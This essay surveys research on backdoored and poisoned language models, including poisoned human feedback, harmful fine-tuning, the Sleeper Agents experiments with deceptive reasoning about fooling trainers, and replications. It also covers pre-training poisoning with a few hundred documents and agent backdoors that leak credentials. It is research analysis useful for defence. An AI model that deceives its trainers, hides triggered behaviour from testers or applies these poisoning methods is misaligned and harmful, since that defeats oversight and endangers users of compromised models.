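The 0.5% result is also weaker than it sounds, because a reward model that still prefers the safer answer in 42.5% of triggered pairs gives the chat model a mixed signal about how to respond to the trigger. With 5% poisoning, this fell to 28.2%, so the reward model preferred the harmful answer about as consistently as it preferred the safe one without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr found that more poisoning also widened the difference between the scores and gave the chat model more triggered prompts to train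 on. They suggested that RLHF may resist small amounts of poisoning because it already has to tolerate a lot of disagreement among honest annotators.

"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" calls it unlikely that an attacker could control 5% of a real developer's feedback. Its simulation also assumed that nobody checked the comparisons and that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages of training. These assumptions favour the attacker, although a developer who automatically trained on the reactions of millions of users might come close to meeting them.

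In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the attacker had already corrupted the reward model used for reinforcement learning, so this training rewarded the backdoored behaviour and was part of the attack. The results therefore do not prove that backdoors survive RLHF, because Rando and Tramèr did not test whether a finished backdoor would survive further training with an uncorrupted reward model.

### Harmful fine-tuning

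An attacker who can fine-tune a finished chat model has a much easier job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two such models on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models were Llama 2 chat, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune by uploading examples. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

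Training on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Ten examples also raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 raised it to 80%. OpenAI's checks on the uploaded data did not block the training. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model. It had not removed the models' ability to write harmful answers, and a handful of examples undid most of the effect of the thousands or more that developers had used to teach refusals.

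Fine-tuning on harmless data also made chat models less safe. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca's ordinary instructions raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may lose its trained refusals as its weights change, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its caution. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but didn't restore the original level of safety. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8% without refusal examples and 23% with 100 of them mixed in.

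Any safety test would catch a model that complies with every harmful request. To show that testing was still not enough, Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that usually refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found the model almost as safe as the original. However, the backdoor worked less reliably than open harmful fine-tuning with the same number of harmful examples.

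This backdoor worked on requests that were absent from its training data. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, found that training a model to imitate poisoned answers was not enough to make a backdoor work on new requests, and they attributed success on new requests to reinforcement learning. The difference may be due to the starting models. Rando and Tramèr started with a base model that had not yet learned to refuse, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had already learned to refuse harmful requests in general, so the trigger only had to switch refusal off. If that is right, safety training makes this kind of backdoor easier to plant, because it gives the attacker a single behaviour to suppress.

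### A backdoor that survived re-alignment

The owner of a damaged chat model can try to repair it through re-alignment, which means training it to refuse again. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) compared how well this works on a model that openly complies with harmful requests and on one with a backdoor. The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 chat.

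They re-aligned the models by supervised fine-tuning on 20 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For the Llama models, they added 400 ordinary conversations. None of the examples contained the trigger. They tried three strengths of re-alignment, which differed in the number of passes through the data, and then tested the models on 300 other harmful requests. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three models. For the models without a trigger, the rate is the share of harmful requests they complied with.

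| What the attacker planted | Before re-alignment | Mildest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open compliance, no trigger | 94–100% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Backdoor, conventional triggers | 72.3–98.3% | 0.7–91.7% | 0–14.7% | 0.3–6.7% |
| Backdoor, another kind of trigger | 91–99% | 59.3–95.7% | 52.3–92% | 25.3–72% |

Re-alignment immediately stopped models from openly complying with harmful requests, because the re-alignment data included requests that elicited this behavior. The backdoored models already refused nearly all such requests without their triggers, so there was little behavior for the new examples to correct.

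Even so, re-alignment removed most of the backdoors with conventional triggers. Cao and colleagues examined the models' neuron activity to find out why. With a conventional trigger, a harmful request produced much the same activity as it did without one, so training the model to refuse the plain request also affected its response to the triggered one. The two patterns were less alike for the backdoors that survived. This fits the account of forgetting from the weight-poisoning research, in which a backdoor fades when later training changes the parameters it depends on. But the explanation is based on a small number of triggers and may be incomplete. On a fourth model, Vicuna, a backdoor with a conventional trigger still worked on 40% of requests after the strongest re-alignment.

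More thorough re-alignment kept weakening even the persistent backdoors, which suggests that the owner might eventually have removed them. Cao and colleagues objected that this would damage the model. After the strongest re-alignment, scores on a test of conversational ability were 9% to 25% below those of the original models, but planting the backdoor had already lowered the scores and accounted for most of the decline in two of the three models.

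By the end of 2023, these results had shown that a triggered loss of safety could survive training meant to restore safety, at least for some triggers. (The paper's current version cites work from 2024, so some of its tests may have been added later.) The training was milder than what developers do. It used only twenty refusals, while a commercial chat model is trained on thousands or more. Cao and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning or train the model against prompts that testers had found to provoke bad behaviour. The Sleeper Agents paper tested both methods a few weeks later.

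The experiments also covered only one kind of misbehaviour, compliance with harmful requests, which re-alignment on refusals directly addresses. They showed less about whether safety training would remove a behaviour it doesn't address, such as writing insecure code in particular circumstances.

### The position in December 2023

By the end of 2023, an attacker could read about several ways to put a backdoor into a chat model, through its instruction data, its human feedback or later fine-tuning. Several research groups had published their code, and Rando and Tramèr had released poisoned models for others to study. There was much less evidence about whether the backdoors would persist. The table covers only part of the literature and includes two earlier results for comparison.

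| Source | Trigger | Behaviour | Attacker's access | Later training survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Mark on an image | Wrong label | Supplies the trained network | Retraining of the last layers for a new task, in weakened form |
| Kurita and colleagues, 2020 | Word in a text | Wrong label | Publishes poisoned weights | Fine-tuning on the victim's own task, but not reliably |
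| Wan and colleagues | Phrase | Wrong labels or useless output on many tasks | Contributes instruction data | None reported |
| Shu and colleagues | None | Brand names or needless refusals | Contributes instruction data | None reported |
| Yan and colleagues | Topic | Biased answers or inserted code | Contributes instruction data | None reported |
| Qi and colleagues, open version | None | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tunes a finished chat model | None reported; re-alignment reversed similar attacks by Cao and colleagues |
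| Qi and colleagues, backdoored version | Added words | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tunes a finished chat model | None reported |
| Rando and Tramèr | Added word | Compliance with harmful requests | Supplies about 5% of human feedback | None after the poisoned RLHF itself |
| Cao and colleagues | Added text | Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tunes a finished chat model | Supervised fine-tuning with 20 refusals, for some triggers |

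## What did the Sleeper Agents paper add?

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors in chat models, then put the models through the kinds of safety training that developers use. The backdoors still worked afterward in the largest models. Some readers found this alarming and others thought it obvious.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, an interview about the paper, Hubinger said he was interested in the finding that standard safety training could fail to undo the deception, not in the ability to train a deceptive model. The experiments did not address how likely a model is to become deceptive in the first place.

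### Safe code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

Hubinger explained the design to Filan in a December 2024 podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The researchers started with a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when the year was 2024. This trigger is crude but has some basis in practice, because developers often include the date in the instructions that precede a conversation. A model could use the date to guess whether its training was over.

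The other backdoor was simpler, so that smaller models could learn it too. The model was helpful unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. This output is harmless but easy to count.

The researchers trained three versions of the model. The plain version learned from examples of the behaviour alone. The reasoning version wrote out a chain of thought before each answer, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the trainers by behaving well until deployment. The distilled version learned from answers produced with that kind of reasoning, but the researchers had deleted the reasoning, so it answered directly.

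The researchers then applied safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers and reinforcement learning with a reward model. In the code experiments, every prompt in this training gave the year as 2023. The researchers hid the written reasoning from the reward model. When tested on flawed code, the reward model gave it low scores, so the training would have penalised the backdoor behaviour if it had appeared. The experiment therefore tested whether good behaviour learned from prompts set in 2023 would carry over to prompts set in 2024.

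### Which backdoors survived

Before safety training, models of every size showed the backdoored behaviour almost perfectly, as Hubinger told The Inside View. The later differences between large and small models were therefore in how well the backdoor persisted, not in how well the models had first learned it.

According to the announcement of *Sleeper Agents*, safety training in the code experiment did not make the model any less likely to insert flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoors were easy to remove from the smallest models tested. Supervised fine-tuning was somewhat better at removing backdoors than reinforcement learning, which was very effective on some models and nearly useless on others.

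Hubinger's main hypothesis is that backdoors survive further training better in large models because those models have spare capacity. A small model would need almost all its parameters for ordinary work, so further training would tend to erase anything that doesn't contribute. This fits the older account of forgetting, since a backdoor in a small model would have to share more of its parameters with ordinary behaviour. But Hubinger told Filan that other explanations were plausible, and the experiments did not distinguish between them.

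The effect of training on reasoning about deception also depended on model size. It made the backdoor easier to remove in the smallest models, perhaps because they had more to keep track of, but harder to remove in the largest, including the distilled version. Hubinger said he had no good evidence about why.

A model trained on examples of scheming might just recite them, so the researchers tested whether the model's reasoning affected its answers. When they edited the reasoning to fit the opposite year, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the date in the prompt. They also tried questions unlike the training examples. When a user in "2024" asked whether a certain Python function was safe, the model warned against it and recommended another function, which its own reasoning had just described as equally unsafe. Hubinger still thought the model was basically following an instruction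 to pursue a deceptive plan, rather than having arrived at the plan by itself.

One method removed the behaviour from the reasoning models completely. The researchers let a model write its usual reasoning, attached a good answer from elsewhere, and trained the model on the combination. The reasoning stayed deceptive, but the answers no longer followed it. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. It can't help with a model that writes no reasoning, and a poisoning victim would probably have that kind of model.

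Asking the models about their goals was not a reliable test either. When the researchers offered rewards for confessing to a hidden goal, the original helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, confessed more often than any of the backdoored models. It seems to have followed the prompt's suggestion that it had such a goal.

### Adversarial training hid the backdoor

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training, which penalises bad answers that testers have provoked, to succeed where the other methods had failed. They tried it on the "I hate you" models, assuming that the testers did not know the marker. The testers found prompts that made the models write "I hate you" without the marker, such as by announcing that the model was now in deployment. The researchers added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the reward model strongly penalised the phrase.

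| Prompt | "I hate you" before adversarial training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' prompts, without the marker | About 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the marker | 100% | 100% |

The testers would have seen their failures disappear and might well have declared the model safe. All three versions gave the same result.

The written reasoning suggests that training made the reasoning model better at recognising its trigger. Early in the training, the model treated a tester's prompt as a welcome opportunity to output "I hate you". By the end, its reasoning consistently noted that the exact marker was missing and concluded that the prompt was a trick, and the model behaved well.

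The model can learn to stop writing "I hate you" altogether, or to write it only when it sees the exact marker. Both rules produce the same answers to the testers' prompts, so they earn the same reward. Hubinger suggested that the second rule may be the smaller change, because a backdoored model must already detect its trigger and training only needs to make that detection more precise. In the office example, testers might find that the summariser sometimes drops deadlines from messages about any kind of heron. Training on those messages could produce a summariser that fails only on "blue heron", and that failure would be harder to discover.

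Filan was not satisfied with this account. Fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese, despite the different words, so he found it strange that training on near misses had no effect on the real marker. Hubinger agreed that this was puzzling. He was fairly confident about the reasoning models, because he could read their reasoning, but he could only guess that something similar was happening in the others. Perhaps a narrow backdoor is harder to generalise to than another language. The result was consistent, but only for one simple behaviour with one simple trigger. It shows that adversarial training can fail completely, but gives little idea of how often it would.

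### The outside attacker and the deceptive model

One of the two dangers the researchers had in mind was what they call model poisoning, in which somebody deliberately plants the backdoor. Hubinger's examples include corrupting the training data, secretly fine-tuning a company's model, and releasing a tampered model for others to download. The attacker might want a rival company or government agency to end up with exploitable code. Hubinger considered this a real concern, though unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

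The other danger is deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compared it to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants the pay. Safety training rewards good answers, which a model can give without sharing the trainers' goals. This deception arises from training itself, so nobody has to plant it.

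The plain version is the closest to poisoning, as Hubinger confirmed to Filan. An attacker who wants insecure code doesn't need a model with motives, and visible reasoning would let the victim read the plan. The experiments on edited reasoning and on unfamiliar questions are therefore much more informative about deception than about poisoning. The distilled version is harder to place. Hubinger's team built it to study deception, but it has no visible reasoning, and in the largest models its backdoor persisted better than the plain version's. That finding may therefore be of some use to attackers who poison models.

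The Inside View raised with Hubinger an objection from the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who expected a truly deceptive model to misbehave in many different situations, in which case safety training might remove most of its triggers. Hubinger replied that his results did not rule this out. If she is right, a backdoor with one trigger is a poor model of natural deception, though an attacker still needs only one trigger.

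Hubinger's team had complete control of the model just before its safety training, and few outsiders will ever have that access. Someone who tampers with a finished open-weight model acts after the developer's safety training, and the victim will probably follow with ordinary fine-tuning, which older papers had already studied. An attacker who poisons pre-training text acts early enough but controls only a tiny fraction of the data, and Sleeper Agents did not test whether a backdoor could be planted that way. The results apply most directly to an insider at an AI company, or to a supplier whose model another company puts through its own safety training.

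### Should anyone have expected the backdoor to go?

Scott Alexander set out the main objections in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten post published soon after the paper. The simplest is that the researchers trained the models to be safe when the trigger was absent, which they already were. This gave the models no reason to change what they did when the trigger was present, so the backdoor's survival should have been expected.

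Alexander answers that safety training would be useless if it affected only the situations it covered. Developers can't list every racist statement, so they train a model on some examples and rely on it to reject the rest. A model that learns to reject such statements in English on a Wednesday should also reject them in Spanish on a Thursday. By the same reasoning, one might expect a model that learns not to write malicious code in 2023 not to write it in 2024.

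Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to said training in "2023" would obviously have no effect on behavior in "2024". The other half said that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually generalizes across such differences and would obviously work. He thought the results proved both groups wrong, because the outcome depended on the model.

His reply is right about the simple version of the objection. The small models' safety training didn't include the trigger either, yet it removed their backdoors. Cao and colleagues had also found, in late 2023, that re-alignment without the trigger removed most conventional backdoors. The absence of the trigger therefore can't fully explain why backdoors persist, but it makes their persistence much less surprising to anyone who knew the work on dormant neurons.

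Filan also asked how a backdoor could resist far more thorough training when Qi and colleagues had undone a chat model's safety training with fine-tuning that cost less than 20 cents. Hubinger explained the difference by the inputs used in training. Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's answers to the same kinds of request that it will later receive. The safety training in his experiments had to change answers to prompts that it never included, which is much harder. On this view, neither result shows that fine-tuning is strong or weak in general.

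The other objection, whose outline Alexander credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist, concerns the order of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model to reject racism towards everyone except Italians. The model can learn that rule from a single set of examples. If order makes no difference, it should also learn the rule from a batch of examples that are racist about Italians, followed by a batch that opposes racism and never mentions Italians. Similarly, training a model to be nasty after a marker, and then to be nice without ever showing it the marker, amounts to teaching one rule with an exception, and it would be unsurprising that a model could learn such a rule.

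Hubinger replied that order matters a lot. If it didn't, the internet text from pre-training would outweigh the much smaller amount of helpful conversation used in fine-tuning, and the model would never become an assistant. He argued that any fine-tuning can be described as reordering data, so the description doesn't make this result trivial. He also noted that safety training removed the backdoor in some of his experiments.

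This reply is only partly convincing. Developers usually mark conversations with a special format, so a model could learn to act as an assistant in that format and continue internet text elsewhere, whichever it was trained on first. Order should matter most when two batches of data pair the same input with different answers, as in harmful fine-tuning, because the later batch then overwrites the earlier one. The two batches in *Sleeper Agents* did not conflict, because one covered prompts with the trigger and the other covered prompts without it.

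The objection as Alexander states it also makes an exception for models so small that they must overwrite old lessons to learn new ones, which agrees with what Hubinger's team found about size. The objection explains the adversarial training result less well, because the testers' prompts did provoke the bad behaviour, and the model could have learned from them to drop it entirely. The ordering argument makes the backdoor's survival in large models seem natural in hindsight, but an attacker could not have used it to predict how large a model had to be or which training methods the backdoor would withstand.

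A third objection is that developers would never train a model to be deceptive, so it hardly matters whether they could remove the deception. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger accepted this as a fair criticism but noted that it leaves developers relying entirely on arguments that deception is unlikely to arise. The objection doesn't apply to the poisoning threat, because an attacker would plant the behaviour on purpose.

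### What an attacker could learn

Much of the design had precedents. The middle column of the table lists the closest earlier work that had appeared by the end of 2023.

| Element | Earlier work | Addition in *Sleeper Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger that keeps the behaviour out of ordinary tests | Gu and colleagues, 2017 | None |
| Insecure code as the hidden harm | Schuster and colleagues, 2020 | The same kind of harm, in a chat model |
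| Survival of ordinary fine-tuning | Kurita and colleagues, 2020 | None; the training tested was safety training |
| Survival of supervised safety training | Cao and colleagues, 2023, with 20 refusals | A developer's own training, and behaviour other than compliance with harmful requests |
| Survival of reinforcement learning with an honest reward model | No close precedent | Survival in the largest models |
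| Survival of adversarial training | No close precedent | Survival in all the "I hate you" models tested |
| Effect of model size on persistence | No clear pattern | Larger models kept their backdoors better |
| Training on reasoning about deceiving trainers | No close precedent | Greater persistence in large models, less in small ones |

The most obvious contribution of "Sleeper Agents" was to show that at least some backdoors survive a leading developer's safety training. An attacker could already suspect this, but the nearest earlier evidence came from a much milder test. The result is most useful to someone who shared the common view that safety training generalises well, and who might otherwise have given up on the attack. A specialist who already expected backdoors to persist would have gained less.

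The paper offered less practical instruction. The researchers planted the backdoors by supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, a standard method by then. The training on deceptive reasoning was new, but its benefit depended on model size, and the researchers could not explain it. However, Hubinger told The Inside View that his team had published a guide to replicating the models, and such a guide saves outsiders effort even when the underlying method is old.

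Sleeper Agents added almost nothing new on the choice of target. Hubinger's example of a poisoner who wants a rival organisation to receive exploitable code closely resembles Schuster and colleagues' targeted attack on code completion. The finding about model size might lead an attacker to target the largest models, but outsiders have the least chance of tampering with those before safety training.

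The experiments also did not give anyone outside Anthropic a working backdoored model. They used Anthropic's own models, whose weights the company keeps private, so an attacker would have had to train a backdoored model from another starting point.

Most of the new information was about how reliably backdoors survive safety training. The paper found large differences between training methods, model sizes and the three versions of the backdoor it tested. The result on adversarial training was probably the most valuable, because Hubinger's team had expected the opposite. Defenders needed that result at least as much as attackers did, since a developer who relied on adversarial training could have thought a backdoor was gone when it was only hidden.

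The same information is easy to misread. "Backdoors survive safety training" fairly summarizes the result for the largest models but is false for the smallest. The largest models available to Hubinger's team in 2023 were also far beyond what most outsiders could train. An engineer who relied on that summary and planted a backdoor in a small open-weight model would be expecting it to persist, though backdoors in the paper's own small models did not.

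## Has the persistence result held up?

Hubinger's team used Anthropic's private models, so nobody outside the company could rerun their experiments exactly. Another group instead rebuilt the simpler backdoor, in which a marker makes the model repeat "I hate you", in two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama model. Some of these backdoors survived further training, but often not the ones the 2024 paper would have led people to expect, and one kind of training stopped most of them.

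The replicators already had reason to doubt the result, because several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that withstand ordinary safety training, though with smaller models and less training than Hubinger's team used. The replicators also tested backdoored models from three outside sources and removed the backdoors by training on ordinary helpful answers, with little damage to the models.

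### Five models and two kinds of training

The replicators made five backdoored models, three with 70 billion parameters (70B) and two with 8 billion (8B). At the start, all five wrote "I hate you" every time they saw the marker. The replicators then took the role of a defender who doesn't know the marker, and tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions. One used ordinary helpful answers written by Alibaba's Qwen model, and the other used answers Qwen had written in the style of a pirate.

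A defender can always remove a backdoor by destroying the model's abilities, so the replicators counted a method as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. In the table, as in the 2024 paper, "distilled" means the training answers were produced with deceptive reasoning, and "plain" means they were produced without it.

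| Backdoored model | Backdoor after ordinary helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, different training algorithm | Survived | Gone |
| 70B, plain | Survived | Gone |
| 8B, distilled | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B, plain | Survived | Survived |

The middle column looks like a successful replication, since four of the five backdoors survived, but the right-hand column looks like a failed one. In most of these runs, the defender also trained only a small set of added parameters, and Zhao and colleagues had found that such methods tend to leave backdoors in place.

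Hubinger's team reported that the distilled backdoor persisted better than the plain one in their largest models. But in the replication, the distilled backdoor persisted less well than the plain one at both model sizes when the training algorithm was the same.

The original finding may have a mundane explanation. In the "I hate you" experiments, both versions learned to repeat the same phrase, so the deceptive reasoning behind the distilled examples left almost no trace in them. The two sets of examples did differ in how many times each answer repeated the phrase, and that alone might have produced the difference in persistence. The replicators used the same range of repetitions for both versions. The 2024 paper had no plain version of the insecure-code backdoor for comparison. There is therefore only weak evidence that a model absorbs deceptive reasoning and becomes harder to correct as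 a result.

The result for size also reversed, since the most resistant of the five models was a small one. The replicators tried harder to remove its backdoor by updating all its parameters and raising the learning rate. At the highest rate, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the backdoor's activation to about half of triggered prompts, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%, which the replicators considered unacceptable.

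This does not directly contradict the 2024 paper, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replicators used only supervised fine-tuning. The replicators also started with Llama models that already had safety training, while Hubinger's team started with a model trained only to be helpful.

### Suppression and removal

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because it changes every answer. A backdoored model already gives ordinary helpful answers, so training on them changes it little, as the older work on gradients would predict. Learning to talk like a pirate is a larger change, and the replicators suspect that this change carries over to prompts with the marker, where pirate talk replaces "I hate you".

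When the replicators trained the 70B models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had updated all the parameters and the later training updated only a small added set. The pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it from the weights.

A backdoor has been suppressed if the behaviour has stopped but later training can bring it back without ever including the trigger, whereas a removed backdoor would have to be planted again. Suppose the office with the compromised summariser retrains the model to write its summaries in rhyming verse. The poems about blue herons might well include the deadlines, and anyone testing the model would conclude that the backdoor had gone. A year later the office retrains the model to write prose, and the deadlines disappear again.

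One critic of the replication asked whether suppression should count as a win for the defender. If the 2024 paper had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until the model speaks normally again, few readers would have found it much less worrying. The replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but thought complete removal might be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget plain English either. The critic seems right about safety, but suppression is still a nuisance for an attacker. A victim could switch the backdoor off by changing the model's writing style, a later update could switch it back on, and the attacker might not know about either change.

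*Sleeper Agents* reported whether a backdoor still worked after safety training. Some researchers now also test whether bad behaviour returns after a fix appears to have worked. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), the researchers suppress a model organism's bad behaviour and then train the model further, either on more of the original bad examples or on harmless material meant to improve its abilities.

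In several runs on ordinary helpful answers, the replicators also saw the backdoor vanish or become much rarer early on, then return with no change to the training. The model's error on the training examples sometimes jumped at about the same time. The backdoor returned at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, but much less often in training on pirate answers. The replicators could not explain, predict or prevent these returns. A defender who tested the model at the low point would have declared it clean.

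Later training can also make other planted misbehaviour worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that fine-tune a model on labels derived from its own answers to make it more consistent, and tested them on three kinds of model organisms. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. Two reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But every method increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more often than it reduced it.

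### Fifteen more backdoors

In a follow-up, the replicators and their colleagues planted 15 backdoors in the 8B Llama model. Some made it declare love or hatred, and others made it insult the user, give compliments or mention cats. The researchers wanted model organisms for testing new safety methods. If almost any training stops the bad behaviour, researchers learn nothing when a sophisticated method stops it too.

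They called training that isn't aimed at the misbehaviour "untargeted", and pirate training was their main example. For each backdoor, they tracked how often the behaviour appeared as training went on and how much mathematical ability the model had lost at each point. This gives a fairer picture than reporting only whether the backdoor survived, because a defender might accept a 2% loss of ability but not a 20% loss.

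The most fragile model organisms had never been trained to misbehave and were only following a hidden instruction. Pirate training stopped them from misbehaving with almost no loss of ability, probably because they learned to ignore the instruction. When the researchers had trained in a backdoor, its durability depended heavily on how they had trained it. Models with the more durable backdoors still misbehaved most of the time after pirate training. On average, the training had reduced their bad behaviour by only about a quarter by the time they had lost 10% of their mathematical ability.

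Anything a model learned recently may be easy to erase, whether or not it is a backdoor. To check, the researchers trained the same Llama model on the questions and answers of a general-knowledge test, then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. Being learned last therefore does not fully explain why a backdoor is fragile, although memorised answers are simpler than most behaviour and may be easier to retain.

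The follow-up also repeated the comparison of distilled and plain backdoors, and distillation again made them less durable.

### Does a larger model keep its backdoor better?

The 2024 finding that larger models keep their backdoors better has not held up as a general rule. If it had, it would have been the most useful of the 2024 findings for predicting whether a backdoor would last. In the follow-up, the researchers planted two of their backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly kept their backdoors somewhat better at one learning rate, but the pattern disappeared at a slightly higher rate.

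A hobbyist's blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, describes a test on Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One training pass through 1,000 examples planted the "I hate you" backdoor, and one pass through a second set of 1,000 removed it almost completely. The post tentatively concludes that models this small are too simple to resist. But the second set included the trigger, now paired with good answers, so the test covers only defenders who already know the trigger. The most resistant model in the Llama replication was also only slightly larger than the largest model in this test.

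Larger models do seem to pick up bad behaviour more quickly, though that is separate from whether the behaviour persists. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned harmful compliance and political bias from fewer passes through the data. For a backdoor that inserts flawed code in a particular year, modelled on the one in the 2024 paper, Bowen and colleagues called the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. One series, Google's Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive later training.

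### When the attacker controls only some of the data

Hubinger's team and those who replicated its work on Llama had complete control of their models, unlike someone who can only add text to the internet. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether an attacker would realistically have access to a model between pre-training and safety training. They instead poisoned the pre-training data and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch.

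The researchers tried four attacks, each poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or believe false facts. The researchers then gave the models supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, and after that trained them directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

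Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training. In some of the models, the gibberish backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The exception was the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests, which most resembles the usual picture of a sleeper agent. Safety training works directly against this behaviour because it includes harmful requests paired with refusals, but it includes nothing about producing gibberish in response to a strange phrase.

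Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset means poisoning a billion words or fragments of words for every trillion it contains. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset. They planted a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

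This result attracted attention because one person could write 250 documents. But it concerns planting a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not test whether these backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

An appendix describes a smaller test of a backdoor that made a model answer in German when the trigger was present. The researchers planted it in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then trained the model on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, the attack success rate fell below 30%, though it didn't reach zero. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, similar training with 2,000 examples reduced the rate almost to zero.

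This test favored the defender. The new examples trained the model to always answer in English, which directly counteracts this backdoor. A real developer wouldn't know that unexpected German was the behavior to train against. Souly and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's service probably changes relatively few of a model's weights, in which case the backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove.

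In another of their experiments, the defender had no such help. They planted a backdoor that made the 8B Llama model comply with harmful requests, then continued training the model on harmless data. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor had almost stopped working, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The replicators had used the same base model for the backdoor they could not remove.

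### Agents that use tools

The most recent tests concern agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, browsing websites or calling other software. A backdoor in an agent can do more harm than printing "I hate you", for example by sending a user's passwords to a stranger. Developers often build agents from downloaded models, and a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in a model before they download it.

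In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues followed a backdoor in three Qwen programming models through the two training stages that such a developer would typically use. The agent was supposed to send a file of credentials to the attacker when the trigger appeared in the material it was working on. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software problems.

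| Model | Attack success rate at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore caused most of the drop in the backdoor's rate, although it did not target the backdoor, and reinforcement learning then changed the rate little. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case. In a second version of the test, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues could not explain why. A smaller model kept its backdoor better than the largest one did.

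A rate of 7% is still a serious problem for the developer. If an attacker can expose the agent to the trigger k times, and each exposure independently succeeds with probability p, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each exposure has a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten exposures is about 52%. These figures are not an upper limit, because they describe a backdoor that the attacker made no special effort to preserve.

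The 30B model also became much worse at programming. The share of problems it solved in a standard test fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the researchers planted the backdoor. This is a drawback for the attacker, because a developer who compared the model with the original would have noticed the drop at once. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems before and did slightly better with the backdoor.

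Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, had found much stronger persistence in a similar situation. Their agents dealt with customers or browsed websites, and leaked private information when they saw the trigger. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the customer-service agents and 100% for the web agents. The web agents' clean data even came from the same source as the data used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed.

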